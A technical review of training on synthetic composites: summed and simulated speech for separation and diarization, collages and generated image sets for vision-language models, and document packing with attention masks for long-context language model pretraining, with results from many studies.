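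Sivaraman and colleagues left the networks trained only on audiobook voices out of the main listening test because they did so badly in a preliminary one. Listeners in the preliminary test rated such a network at 25.5 on composites made from meetings, below the 28.1 they gave the unprocessed sound. Training without simulated echoes was even worse. In another early comparison on the meeting composites, training on plain sums of voices gave a change of −2.3 dB, while training on sums with echoes gave +1.3 dB.

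### Conversations in place of mixtures

Speaker diarization means working out who speaks when, without separating the voices. It offers a cleaner test of timing. Landini, Lozano-Diez and colleagues (2022), in *From Simulated Mixtures to Simulated Conversations as Training Data*, combined the voices from thousands of telephone calls in two ways.

The older method, simulated mixtures, strings together pieces of one person's speech with random pauses, does the same for the other person, and adds the two tracks. Because the tracks are made independently, the voices overlap 32% of the time, compared with 10 to 13% in the real calls used for testing. The new method, simulated conversations, puts both speakers' turns into one random sequence and draws the length of each pause or overlap between turns from those measured in real calls. With this method, the voices overlap 8% of the time.

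The researchers trained the same network on 2,480 hours of each kind of training audio and tested it on real two-person calls. The diarization error rate is the total of missed speech, false alarms and speech credited to the wrong person, as a percentage of all speech.

| Training data | Error on real calls | After further training on real calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mixtures | 15.09 | 8.44 |
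| Simulated conversations | 8.64 | 7.28 |

Improving the timing alone helped almost as much as further training on real calls. The share of speech that the network attributed to the wrong speaker fell especially sharply, from 4.0% to 0.7%. The turns still came from unrelated calls, so the speakers weren't responding to each other, but the network could evidently learn this task without that. Measuring the pauses requires some labelled real calls, but a few hours were enough.

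The gain was much smaller on a second set of calls, where the error fell from 23.58 to 22.06. Adding echoes made results worse, probably because people hold a telephone close to the mouth. The simulated conversations therefore have to resemble the recordings the system will be used on. Landini, Diez and colleagues (2022) later extended the method to more speakers and to audio of higher quality than telephone calls in *Multi-Speaker and Wide-Band Simulated Conversations*.

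### Two challenges from 2026

Networks trained on voices simply added together still fail on real conversations. *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a system gets a sample of one person's voice and has to extract that voice from a conversation. The organisers' own systems, trained on fully overlapping LibriMix voices, had token error rates of 0.67 to 0.77, measured in words for English and characters for Mandarin. Across the teams' reports, adapting to real recordings consistently worked better than training on synthetic mixtures alone.

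*Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (Klement, Masuyama and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner of one of the two tracks and gives its error after each stage of training. The first stage used fully overlapping sums and reached an error of 0.53 on the development recordings. Simulated conversations with noise and echoes lowered it to 0.44. The third stage used sums again, but of single voices that distant microphones had picked up in real meetings, and lowered it to 0.39. The team only added voices from the same session, device and channel, to keep the network from telling them apart by the equipment. The last stage used real mixtures, with cleaned-up headset recordings as approximate answers, and lowered the error to 0.37. Composites accounted for most of the improvement, but each stage built on the one before, so real mixtures might have helped more if they had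 come earlier.

The other contest, the Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement Challenge, provides video of the speakers and allows a more direct comparison. Some of its test clips, called "mix", record two people talking together. Others, called "remix", were made by adding together two real recordings of one person each. In the track with undamaged video, the system in *Separate First, Then Associate* (Ling, Guo and Wang, 2026) had a character error rate of 18.6% on the real mixtures and 13.2% on the remixes. The remixes may be easier partly because the team had fine-tuned its network on other remixes. When the team generated extra summed mixtures during training, the error rate on real mixtures rose to 20.7%, while the rate on remixes barely changed.

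Training on summed voices can still work well if the sums include room acoustics. Luo and colleagues passed every training voice through a room impulse response, mixed two to four of the results with noise, and used the challenge's own recordings only to choose settings. Their system had the lowest character error rate in the challenge, 12.3% over both kinds of clip.

### A classifier that recognises the sums

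Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, another entry in the same challenge, measured what happens when a separator trains further on plain sums.

| Training data | Synthetic score | "Real" score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 9.39 | 10.70 |
| Further training on plain sums | 14.05 | 10.49 |
| Varied corpus | 11.15 | 10.70 |

A gain of 4.66 on synthetic mixtures came with a loss of 0.21 on real ones, though the loss may be random variation. The varied corpus has 219,411 mixtures, many with simulated echoes and noise. Zhou and colleagues stress that it narrows the gap between the synthetic and real scores, but training on it left the real score unchanged.

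The table also doesn't specify the score or the recordings used. The values look like SI-SDR in decibels. If so, the "real" column must come from the remixes, because they are the only recordings in this challenge with known separate voices. The table would then compare two kinds of composite and contain no natural mixtures.

The team's final system used a small classifier to tell remixes from real mixtures, then applied noise removal and a volume adjustment only to the clips classified as real. The classifier used only statistics of the sound spectrum and was 98.13% accurate on the development set. Always answering "real" would have been right about 58% of the time. The contest computed SI-SDR and two other scores on the remixes alone, so not applying this processing to the remixes protected those scores, while the processing raised the automatic quality ratings of the real clips.

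Zhou and colleagues openly describe this as a way to improve quality without lowering the other scores. It is also a warning for anyone who relies on composite tests, because simple statistics can distinguish the remixes from real clips even though the remixes consist of real voices in real rooms. One possible reason is that each remix contains the background noise of two recordings. A separator could learn the same cue, whatever it is, without anyone building a classifier, and then behave differently on sums and on real conversations. Here SI-SDR was measured on remixes, so the processing applied to real clips could have ruined the speech without changing that score.

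Automatic quality ratings alone can't fill the gap. Wang and colleagues dropped one such rating, also used by Zhou and colleagues, from their contest's ranking after finding that it agreed only weakly with human listeners. Human transcripts are a sounder basis for testing on natural mixtures. The REAL-TSE organisers recorded each speaker through a headset, and annotators used these recordings to transcribe who said what, even during overlap. People can transcribe a headset recording even when crosstalk makes it too impure for SI-SDR.

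*Identity-Faithful Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with REAL-2MIX and VOXBLINK2-AVSE* (2026) describes recordings that could show how much the addition itself matters. The researchers record two people sitting in the same room, first one reading, then the other, then both together. Adding the first two recordings gives a composite with the same voices, room and microphones as the natural mixture. A difference in error between the two would have to come from the doubled noise, the words read, or the way people speak when someone else is talking.

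## Vision-language models trained on collages and assembled image sets

A speech separator can learn from mixtures of unrelated voices because its task is to separate them. A vision-language model has a similar task when a question concerns only one of several images. But a question about what has changed between two photographs of the same desk requires comparing them.

The simplest image sets researchers have assembled contain unrelated photographs and questions about one of them. Other sets have questions about several photographs together, such as how many dogs they show in total, and a program computes the answers from the photographs' labels. For the most elaborate sets, an image generator makes pictures that are related by design, such as a desk with a cup and the same desk without it.

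The test inputs are not always natural either. Annotators made Mantis-Eval from pictures they found through Google, and in NLVR2, models judge whether a sentence about two photographs from the web is true. Tests that use video frames or several views of one scene are more natural, since their parts occurred together.

### Questions about one image among several

Besides their numbered grids, Liu and colleagues combined unrelated images in two other formats. In the sequence format, the model gets two to five separate images. In the picture-in-picture format, a program shrinks one image to about half the size of another and pastes it into the middle of that image. Each question is about one of the images, whereas mosaic augmentation trains an object detector to find the objects in all four tiles.

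The researchers used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question. Their version, direct preference optimization, makes a chosen answer y_w more likely relative to a rejected answer y_l by minimising

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the question with its images, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability under the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the comparison. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

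The chosen answer is the known correct one. To find rejected answers cheaply, Liu and colleagues let the model answer each question and looked at its attention, the weights it gives to the parts of its input while writing. They computed

R = A_target / A_total

where A_target is the attention on the image in question and A_total is the attention on all images. With two images, an answer becomes a rejected one if R is 0.7 or less. With five images, the threshold is 0.5. The filter doesn't check whether the answer is wrong, so a further step removes about 5% of the pairs, including those in which the two answers hardly differ, such as "apple" and "apples". When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, pick the rejected answers instead, the final average was 42.7, compared with 43.4 for the attention filter.

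The table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.5, an older model trained mostly on single images. HA-DPO is an earlier preference-training method that uses only single images.

| Preference training | MMMU | BLINK | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | MVBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 52.1 | 36.0 | 40.4 |
| Sequences | 37.3 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 51.7 | 40.1 | 42.6 |
| Grids | 37.1 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 51.0 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
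| Picture in picture | 37.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 39.8 | 42.7 |
| All three formats | 36.3 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| HA-DPO | 35.8 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 51.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |

A newer model, InternLM-XC2.5, improved from 53.6 to 57.9 on average. Half of that gain comes from Mantis-Eval, where its score rose from 49.3 to 60.4. Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so this amounts to about 24 more correct answers.

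The three formats did about equally well on LLaVA-v1.5, although the tests show images one after another and never in a grid. Perhaps finding the right image is a skill that doesn't depend on layout, but the gain could also come from something all three formats share, such as the preference training itself. The 0.7-point advantage of combining the formats is not very convincing, because the combined set was also larger (28,900 pairs, versus 20,000 for each format) and the average varied by a similar amount with the number of training epochs (43.3, 42.5 and 43.4 for one, two and three epochs).

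Training on grids alone lowered LLaVA-v1.5's score on NLVR2 from 52.1 to 51.0. NLVR2 is a true-or-false task, so guessing gets about 50%, and the model could hardly do it before or after training. With about 7,000 questions, the 1.1-point drop may be noise. InternLM-XC2.5's rise from 70.7 to 75.2 is better evidence, since that model could already do the task to some extent.

Liu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the added images by training on the same answer pairs with only the image each question is about. HA-DPO, which adds no images, is a rough substitute for that control because its questions and answers also differ. It raised the score on MVBench, a video test and the most natural of the five, by slightly more than the composites did, so a model can gain there without added images. On Mantis-Eval, HA-DPO lowered the score by 7.3 points, so the added images may well have helped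 on that test.

Some of the score differences may have little to do with vision. POVID, another single-image method in the same comparison, scored 21.4 on NLVR2. Each NLVR2 question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. The scoring program probably couldn't read most of POVID's replies. Preference training can also raise a score by making replies easier for the program to read.

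### The same video clips with and without combining

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VISTA*, ran the missing control on video. They made about 400,000 training examples by combining short clips in seven ways. One method shrinks 64 clips to 240 × 135 pixels each and arranges them in an eight-by-eight grid to fill a 1920 × 1080 frame. The question then identifies a clip by its row and column. Other methods hide a short clip in a longer video or paste a small clip over part of a large one. Two methods join clips from the same original video that are at most five seconds apart, so their results are close to natural inputs.

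A language model writes the questions from captions of the clips. For many needle questions, it also writes wrong options based on the surrounding video. A model that misses the needle and answers from the rest of the video will therefore tend to pick a wrong option.

For the control, Ren and colleagues trained Mantis-Idefics2 on the original, uncombined clips. They tested it on Video-MME, which includes long videos, and on HRVideoBench, their own test of small details in high-resolution videos.

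| Training of Mantis-Idefics2 | Video-MME | HRVideoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.4 | 48.5 |
| Original clips, not combined | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| Combined clips | 48.2 | 51.0 |

Training on the uncombined clips gave almost none of the gain on Video-MME, so most of the gain must come from combining them. This is much better evidence for composites than the MIA-DPO results. However, combining clips makes the video longer or larger and also fills it with distractors, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. The HRVideoBench figures are less precise because that test has 200 questions, so the 2.5-point gain amounts to five questions.

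A third model in the study, VideoLLaVA, had what looks like the best result, improving from 32.5 to 47.5 on HRVideoBench. It can hardly have learned to recognize fine detail from the grids, because it shrinks every frame to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves 28 × 28 pixels for each clip. Ren and colleagues also trained it on 300,000 ordinary short videos, which may explain much of the improvement.

### Questions computed from the labels of single photographs

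Vision-language models may be better at ignoring irrelevant images than at combining information from several relevant ones. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) had models count objects in sets of up to 35 photographs from COCO. When one photograph contained all the objects, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 34 lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, from 79.0% to 66.5%. When the objects were spread over two photographs, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 12.5%.

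They therefore made training questions that require several images. Suppose one photograph shows two dogs and a car, another shows a dog and a car, and another shows a dog and a bicycle. Their program, called MIMIC, can ask four kinds of question about such a set:

- **Counting:** How many dogs are there? (Four.)
- **Common:** Which object is in every photograph? (A dog.)
- **Odd one:** Which object is in only a minority of them? (A bicycle.)
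- **Listing:** Which vehicles do the photographs show? (A car and a bicycle.)

The program works out each answer from the labels on the individual photographs, so nobody has to label the set. The photographs are still unrelated, but the question creates a relation between them, and the model has to use more than one to answer it.

Das and colleagues made about 198,000 questions from OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs, and mixed them with about 580,000 ordinary multi-image training questions. They fine-tuned three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision on this mixture. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 41.7 to 51.3 on MuirBench, a multiple-choice test with 12 kinds of question about sets of images. On five other multi-image tests, the average gain was only 1.5 points, and the score on one fell.

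MuirBench scores also rose on tasks other than counting, from 45.3 to 59.9 for matching images and from 30.0 to 43.5 for spotting differences. The score for putting images in order, which none of the four MIMIC tasks involves, fell from 17.2 to 12.5, further below the 22.8 expected from guessing.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the composed questions, because Das and colleagues did not train a model on the 580,000 ordinary questions alone. They also blocked attention between images in the 7B model's deeper layers, so that each image could use information only from itself, while the text could still draw on all of them. They had noticed that attention between images fades in those layers, and blocking it saves a lot of computation. They trained the 7B model only with this masking. Results from the smaller models show what masking might contribute. The table gives MuirBench scores.

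| Size of model | Before | Trained without masking | Trained with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.8 | 33.6 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.1 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | not tested | 51.3 |

Both smaller models scored lower with masking, so it probably doesn't explain the 7B model's gain, and the training data are the likelier cause. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the masked models were also fine-tuned with a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights. On MIMIC's own test, the smallest model's average rose from 45.5 to 49.4 with masking, while the 1.5B model's fell from 54.7 to 46.4. The effect of masking evidently varies a lot between models, and its effect on the 7B model is unknown.

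Das and colleagues also trained the smallest model on one kind of question at a time. The scores below come from MIMIC's own test, which uses different photographs from the training set.

| Training questions | Common | Counting | Odd one | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 29.7 | 8.3 | 22.8 |
| Common only | 73.7 | 32.0 | 3.7 | 30.7 |
| Counting only | 35.8 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 20.7 |
| Odd one only | 34.4 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 31.1 |
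| Listing only | 46.0 | 29.3 | 11.1 | 28.3 |
| All four | 68.5 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |

Training on "common" questions lowered the score on "odd one" questions from 8.3 to 3.7, and training on "odd one" questions lowered the score on "common" ones from 44.7 to 34.4. The model seems to have learned a shortcut. If every training question asks for the object that all the photographs share, the model can ignore the question and name the most widespread object, which is always wrong when the question asks for the odd one. With all four kinds of question in the training set, the model has to use the question to determine the task. Das and colleagues instead attribute the conflict to the different skills that the two tasks need, and the scores fit both explanations.

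Training on one type of question also improved scores on others. Models trained only on "common" or only on "odd one" questions scored higher on listing than models trained on listing, probably because a model has to identify the objects in every photograph before it can compare them.

### Relations built in by an image generator

A program can count dogs across unrelated photographs, but it can't ask what changed between them or whether they show the same dog from two sides. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSynth*, argue that rearranging photographs will never supply a change or a viewpoint that no camera recorded. They generate the pictures instead:

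1. A program picks an object, a setting and an activity that fit together, such as a bicycle, a repair shop and a mechanic at work. A language model turns them into a caption, and an image generator draws the scene.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, describes the objects in the picture eight times. The program keeps facts on which the descriptions agree and discards a picture's count if they disagree.
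3. An image editor adds, removes, replaces or recolours an object, or puts the same object into a new scene. Automatic checks remove failed edits.
4. The program combines the recorded facts into a question and works out the answer.

Some questions use other material, such as generated videos for those about the order of events. The complete set has about 440,000 questions and no real photographs. Matching corresponding points or parts makes up 29% of the set, changes of viewpoint 19%, and changes to a scene 17%.

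The researchers trained two models by reinforcement learning with checked answers and tested them on BLINK, MuirBench and VLM2-Bench, which tests linking people and objects across images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose by 17.7 points, from 53.9 to 71.6, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 6.1 points from 72.6. Qwen3-VL-8B had itself checked the pictures, so its training data depended on its own judgement. It is possible for a model to learn from such data because the program already has a record of what it changed. The model only had to describe one picture at a time to help make a question, but had to compare several to answer it.

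Several of the training tasks resemble tasks in these tests. BLINK, for example, also includes matching points between images. The gains on two further tests, MMIU and DiCoBench, were smaller but clear, between 4.4 and 8.0 points for the two models. The researchers made no questions specifically for DiCoBench, so its gains of 8.0 and 6.4 points are good evidence that the benefit extends beyond the tasks they had in mind.

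Building a relation into a question doesn't guarantee that a model must use it to answer. In ReSynth's patch questions, the model is given a picture with a hole and must choose the missing piece. At first, the program cut the wrong pieces from visible parts of the same picture, so a model could eliminate them by finding where they came from, without using the edges of the hole. After Wang and colleagues stopped taking wrong pieces from visible parts, accuracy rose from 40.00% to 84.67%.

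Questions about changes had a similar problem. If the cup is the only thing that differs between the pictures and only one option mentions a cup, a model can pick that option without working out how the cup changed. The researchers therefore added options that describe the change backwards, such as saying that a cup appeared when it had disappeared. Accuracy at tracking changes rose from 44.75% to 72.15%. These are large effects for data sets of about 10,000 questions each. But Wang and colleagues don't name the tests behind these figures, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement carries over to real photographs.

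Some edits may still leave another cue, because the program cuts out a region, changes it and puts it back into the picture. Any trace of this would mark the changed object, like the seams around pasted products in detector training. The good results on real photographs suggest that the models didn't rely on such traces alone.

Skills learned from generated pairs sometimes transfer less visibly. In *SD-MAR*, Yuan, Bhabesh and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated pairs of scenes and on pairs of charts drawn from economic data. On their own test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 48.0% to 85.0%. On MMBench, a general test, versions of the same model gained about 1.5 points on average. The outside tests mostly use single images, so they can't show whether the models became better at comparing natural images. As with MIMIC, training on one kind of question could harm performance on another.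 Training on the scenes alone lowered accuracy on the charts from 48.8% to 40.8%.

### Can rearranged photographs do the same?

The claim behind ReSynth is literally true, since no arrangement of unrelated photographs shows a desk before and after somebody took a cup. But it doesn't follow that a model needs such pairs to get better at comparing images. MIMIC contains none, and training on it was still associated with a gain of 13.5 points on spotting differences.

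Photographs taken separately can also have something in common. In *Weaving Context Across Images*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected photographs and comics from public websites and used open models to describe each one. A language model then looked for pairs that share an object or event, and other models labelled how the pictures are related and wrote a chain of small questions leading to a larger one. This produced 150,000 examples without any new pictures. The table compares the effects on MuirBench, and its last column gives the gain as a share of the answers the model got wrong before training.

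| Training data | Model | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues: computed relations | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 41.7 | 51.3 | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues: relations found in existing pictures | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 41.8 | 49.6 | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues: relations found in existing pictures | Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 44.5 | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues: generated relations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 70.5 | 32% |
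| Wang and colleagues: generated relations | Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.7 | 80.1 | 24% |

Training on existing pictures can improve a model's score on sets of images. Training on generated ones removed a larger share of the errors, but the studies also differ in their models, training methods and amounts of data, so the table doesn't show that the generated relations were the reason. Wang and colleagues' comparison of ReSynth with two earlier methods based on existing pictures has the same weakness. The earlier methods averaged at most 60.3 on the three main tests, compared with 71.6 for ReSynth, but they used at most 87,000 training examples instead of 440,000. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since ReSynth's scores had already risen sharply after about 73,000 questions, a sixth of its data.

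ReSynth also includes questions that need no generated relation, such as how many cups there are in total in two independent pictures. Training without the edited pairs and new viewpoints would show how much they contribute, but the researchers report no such run. A fair way to test the claim would be to train one model by the same method on equal numbers of computed, found and generated relations.

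The form of the question may matter as well. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses chained questions about single photographs, in which each step depends on the one before. Replacing these with single-step questions lowered a model's average on five tests from 70.4 to 64.3. Some of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore come from their chained questions, regardless of how the pictures are related.

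Relations that a camera recorded are also easy to find within a single photograph or video. In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut each of 118,000 COCO photographs into nine patches, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the correct order. The patches come from the same photograph, so only their arrangement is artificial. The model earned a reward of 1 for a completely correct order and, for a partly correct one, 0.2 times the share of patches in the right place, or about 0.13 for six of nine. Without this partial reward, the model never learned the task, because it almost never got all nine patches right by chance.

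Training on the puzzles raised scores on all 13 image tests that Wu and colleagues report, by 3.2 points on average. Puzzles with only four patches helped less. Most of the tests use a single image, so the gains are stronger evidence of better perception than of a better ability to compare images.

The researchers also shuffled video clips, whose relations are closer to those ReSynth generates because video records how a scene changes. They cut each of 100,000 videos into six clips and removed 5% of the frames from both ends of every clip. Otherwise, the last frame of one clip would look almost the same as the first frame of the next, and the model could join clips by matching these frames without understanding what happens in them. With 64 frames per video, the trained model improved from 52.4 to 57.6 on AoTBench, which tests whether a model can tell which way time runs, and from 51.5 to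 54.5 on CVBench, which asks questions across several videos. Existing video can therefore supply some of the relations that separate photographs lack, but not others, such as the same cup appearing in two unrelated rooms.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on image sets

Two of these studies trained the same model on the same composites by both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The results for ReSynth look dramatic:

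| Training on ReSynth | BLINK | MuirBench | VLM2-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 53.3 | 56.3 | 52.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.1 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 65.5 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 80.1 | 81.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning had taught the models to reply in the format of the training questions, and they kept doing so on VLM2-Bench, which expects other formats. Their zeros therefore do not mean that they had forgotten how to compare images. On BLINK, supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did nearly as well as reinforcement learning, so that model had learned much of the same skill. The low scores on MuirBench may also be partly due to format, but Qwen3-VL-8B's loss of 15 points still matters to anyone who wants to use the model. Scoring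 the same replies by their meaning would show how much skill the supervised models had.

The picture puzzles gave a milder version of this result. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on the 13 image tests by 1.2 points on average, compared with 3.2 for reinforcement learning, though it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on two tests of spatial understanding. Its worst result was a loss of 5.3 points on LISA-Grounding, where the model has to give an object's location, a very different kind of answer from the order of nine patches. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning overfits to the puzzles. Kabra and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods with text.

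One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it builds on solutions the model already writes. If the replies in supervised fine-tuning all have the same few forms, the model learns those forms too.

Supervised fine-tuning on composites doesn't always fail. Das and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues all report gains from it on tests they did not build themselves. Das and colleagues mixed in almost three ordinary questions for every composed one, which probably kept the model able to answer in many forms. Object detectors trained on pasted objects also did much better when natural photographs stayed in the training set. ReSynth's supervised runs included no ordinary questions. Repeating the runs with them would show whether the training method or the narrow range of replies caused the zeros.

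## Language models pretrained on short documents joined into long ones

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Unlike a vision-language model answering a question about a collage, it gets no question that indicates which part of the input is relevant. The text it can take into account at once is its context window. Developers usually start with windows of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (4K to 8K) and later continue training with longer ones, often 128K, so that the model can use a whole book or a large set of files.

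Long documents are rare. *NExtLong* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.81% of 8 million documents sampled from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had more than 8,192 tokens. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found that documents of at least 64K tokens held about 57 billion of the 627 billion tokens in SlimPajama, a mixed collection. More than half of those 57 billion were in books.

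Developers fill the context window with several documents, a practice called packing, because leaving most of it empty would waste computing power. In the simplest version, a program makes the composite input by picking documents at random and putting a boundary marker between them.

### What a model can learn across a boundary

Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a window contains a soup recipe A followed by an unrelated football article b₁, b₂, and so on. The recipe holds no information about the article, so

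P(bₜ₊₁ | A, b₁, …, bₜ) = P(bₜ₊₁ | b₁, …, bₜ)

for the best possible predictions. Looking back past the boundary can't lower the loss, and any influence the recipe has on the prediction is noise that training tends to remove.

*In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an earlier document helps a model predict a later one. An article reports that FIFA set the prize money for the 2022 World Cup at $42 million and calls it the highest so far. If an earlier document in the window mentions that the prize had never exceeded $10 million, the model can work out the continuation. If the model gave the word "highest" a probability of 10% after an unrelated document, such as a recipe, and 50% after the related one, its loss on that word would fall from 2.3 to 0.7.

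Random packing may also train a model to use only nearby text. When 1,000-token documents fill a 128K-token window, less than 1% of the text before the last token comes from the same document as that token. A model that used only the last few thousand tokens would predict such windows almost as well as one that used the whole window, but it would fail on a novel whose ending depends on its first chapter.

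Still, random packing can help. Gao, Wu and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B, which has an 8K-token window, on about 4 billion tokens of short documents randomly packed into 128K-token sequences. Its average score on long-text tests rose from 13.4 to 52.9. They also changed how the model encodes token positions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Presumably the model could already use information from a few thousand tokens back and mainly had to adapt to larger distances.

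### Masks between documents

A language model uses earlier tokens through attention. A mask can set the attention weights to zero for everything outside the current document, so that token i can use token j only if

j ≤ i and doc(i) = doc(j)

With masks that block attention between documents, a packed window works like a batch of separate short texts, so the model learns neither to ignore distant text nor to use it. Masks also save computation by skipping comparisons between tokens in different documents. With 64 documents of 1K tokens in a 64K window, only one comparison in 64 remains. The saving is smaller in practice. Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained about 12% faster with masks, on a mix in which long documents made up more than half of the text.

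In the same experiment, masks raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 53.6 to 54.6 on six kinds of long-text task and from 64.9 to 65.5 on short tasks. The long-text gain came from re-ranking (sorting search results by relevance), where the score rose from 20.4 to 29.4. The other five scores fell by half a point on average. *KORMo* (2025) reports a similar overall gain, from 43.4% to 44.5%, for a small test model trained on English. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) compared masks, boundary markers and plain joining at 64K in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Both masks and markers beat plain joining, and masks did best at the longest lengths.

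Packing seems to do harm only when models can attend across documents. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on packed documents needed more documents to learn to combine facts. The difference disappeared when the researchers blocked attention between documents.

Developers still differ on whether to mask attention between documents packed into one sequence. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the makers of Llama 3 found that masks made little difference in ordinary pretraining but were important for very long context windows, while DeepSeek-V3 packs documents without masks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent recipe that uses masks, restarts the position count at each document boundary, and excludes the first token of each new document from the loss.

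### Related documents in one window

Masks make no sense if the documents are supposed to inform each other. Shi and colleagues put related documents together in these steps:

1. Turn the first 512 tokens of each document into a vector, and find the ten documents with the most similar vectors.
2. Remove near-duplicates.
3. Start from a document with few neighbours, move to its most similar unused neighbour, and repeat. When no unused neighbour is left, jump to another document with few neighbours.
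4. Cut the resulting chain into windows of 8,192 tokens.

They trained models from scratch on 306 billion tokens of web text, some with the documents in this order and others with them in random order. The table shows the results for the largest models, which have 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Random order | Related documents together |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, which needs facts from several documents | 10.5 | 21.9 |
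| Six reading tests including HotpotQA, average | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, no documents given | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Natural Questions, ten Wikipedia documents given | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Five long-text tasks from SCROLLS, average | 32.5 | 34.1 |

The new order helped the model when it had documents to read but not when it answered from memory, which is good evidence that the model got better at using its context. The largest gain is on HotpotQA, whose related documents resemble the training windows. The SCROLLS tasks, which include answering questions about stories and research papers and summarizing meetings, are closer to natural use, and the gain there is 1.6 points. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each SCROLLS task first and suspect that this narrowed the gap between the models.

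Removing near-duplicates turned out to be essential. Shi and colleagues tested a smaller model on Wikipedia and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity was 8.2 with documents in random order and 7.3 with related documents grouped together, but 8.3 when the groups still included near-duplicates. A model can predict a near-duplicate by copying the earlier version, so it learns to look back only to copy.

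In *Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization* (2023), Staniszewski, Tworkowski and colleagues applied the idea to already trained models. Their method, SPLICE, starts from a random document, appends the k most similar unused ones, then repeats this for each of them until the window is full. They mostly used k = 1, which produces a chain. They trained models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on 2 to 5.4 billion tokens at a context length of 32K. Half of the data was ordinary text packed at random, to keep the models from overfitting to the artificial windows. The other half was code, partly mixed with posts from question-and-answer sites for the larger models. In the comparison models, this half was also packed at random.

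In a needle test, researchers plant a sentence somewhere in a long text and ask a model about it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with SPLICE found the sentence at every position. The same model trained on random packing found it only near the end of the text, which is consistent with having learned to ignore distant text. On an artificial task of following a chain of variable assignments, SPLICE raised the score from 29.8 to 51.8.

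Results on less artificial tasks hardly changed. On Qasper, which asks questions about research papers, the same model improved from 29.0 to 29.7, and on HotpotQA from 31.0 to 31.2. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 32.0 on Qasper with either kind of packing. Gains were clearer when models classified questions after reading hundreds of labelled examples. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 73.9% to 79.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 75.3% to 76.6%.

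### One document spread across the window

Related documents share a topic, but one may still be of little use for predicting the next. Gao, Wu and colleagues instead start from a single document, whose parts do depend on each other, and move the parts away from each other. Their method, NExtLong, works as follows:

1. Split a document at line breaks into chunks m₁, m₂, …, mₚ.
2. Cut the rest of the training collection into chunks of similar length.
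3. For each mᵢ, find the k chunks from other documents that resemble it most, and insert them after it.
4. Join everything into one text, [m₁, similar chunks, m₂, similar chunks, …], and train the model to predict every token of it.

Suppose the first chunk of an article mentions that a bridge opened in 1931, the second describes the seventh anniversary of the opening, and chunks about other bridges are inserted between them as distractors. To predict the year 1938, the model has to find the right date among thousands of tokens about other bridges. The insertion artificially lengthens the distance between the two dates but leaves their natural dependency unchanged.

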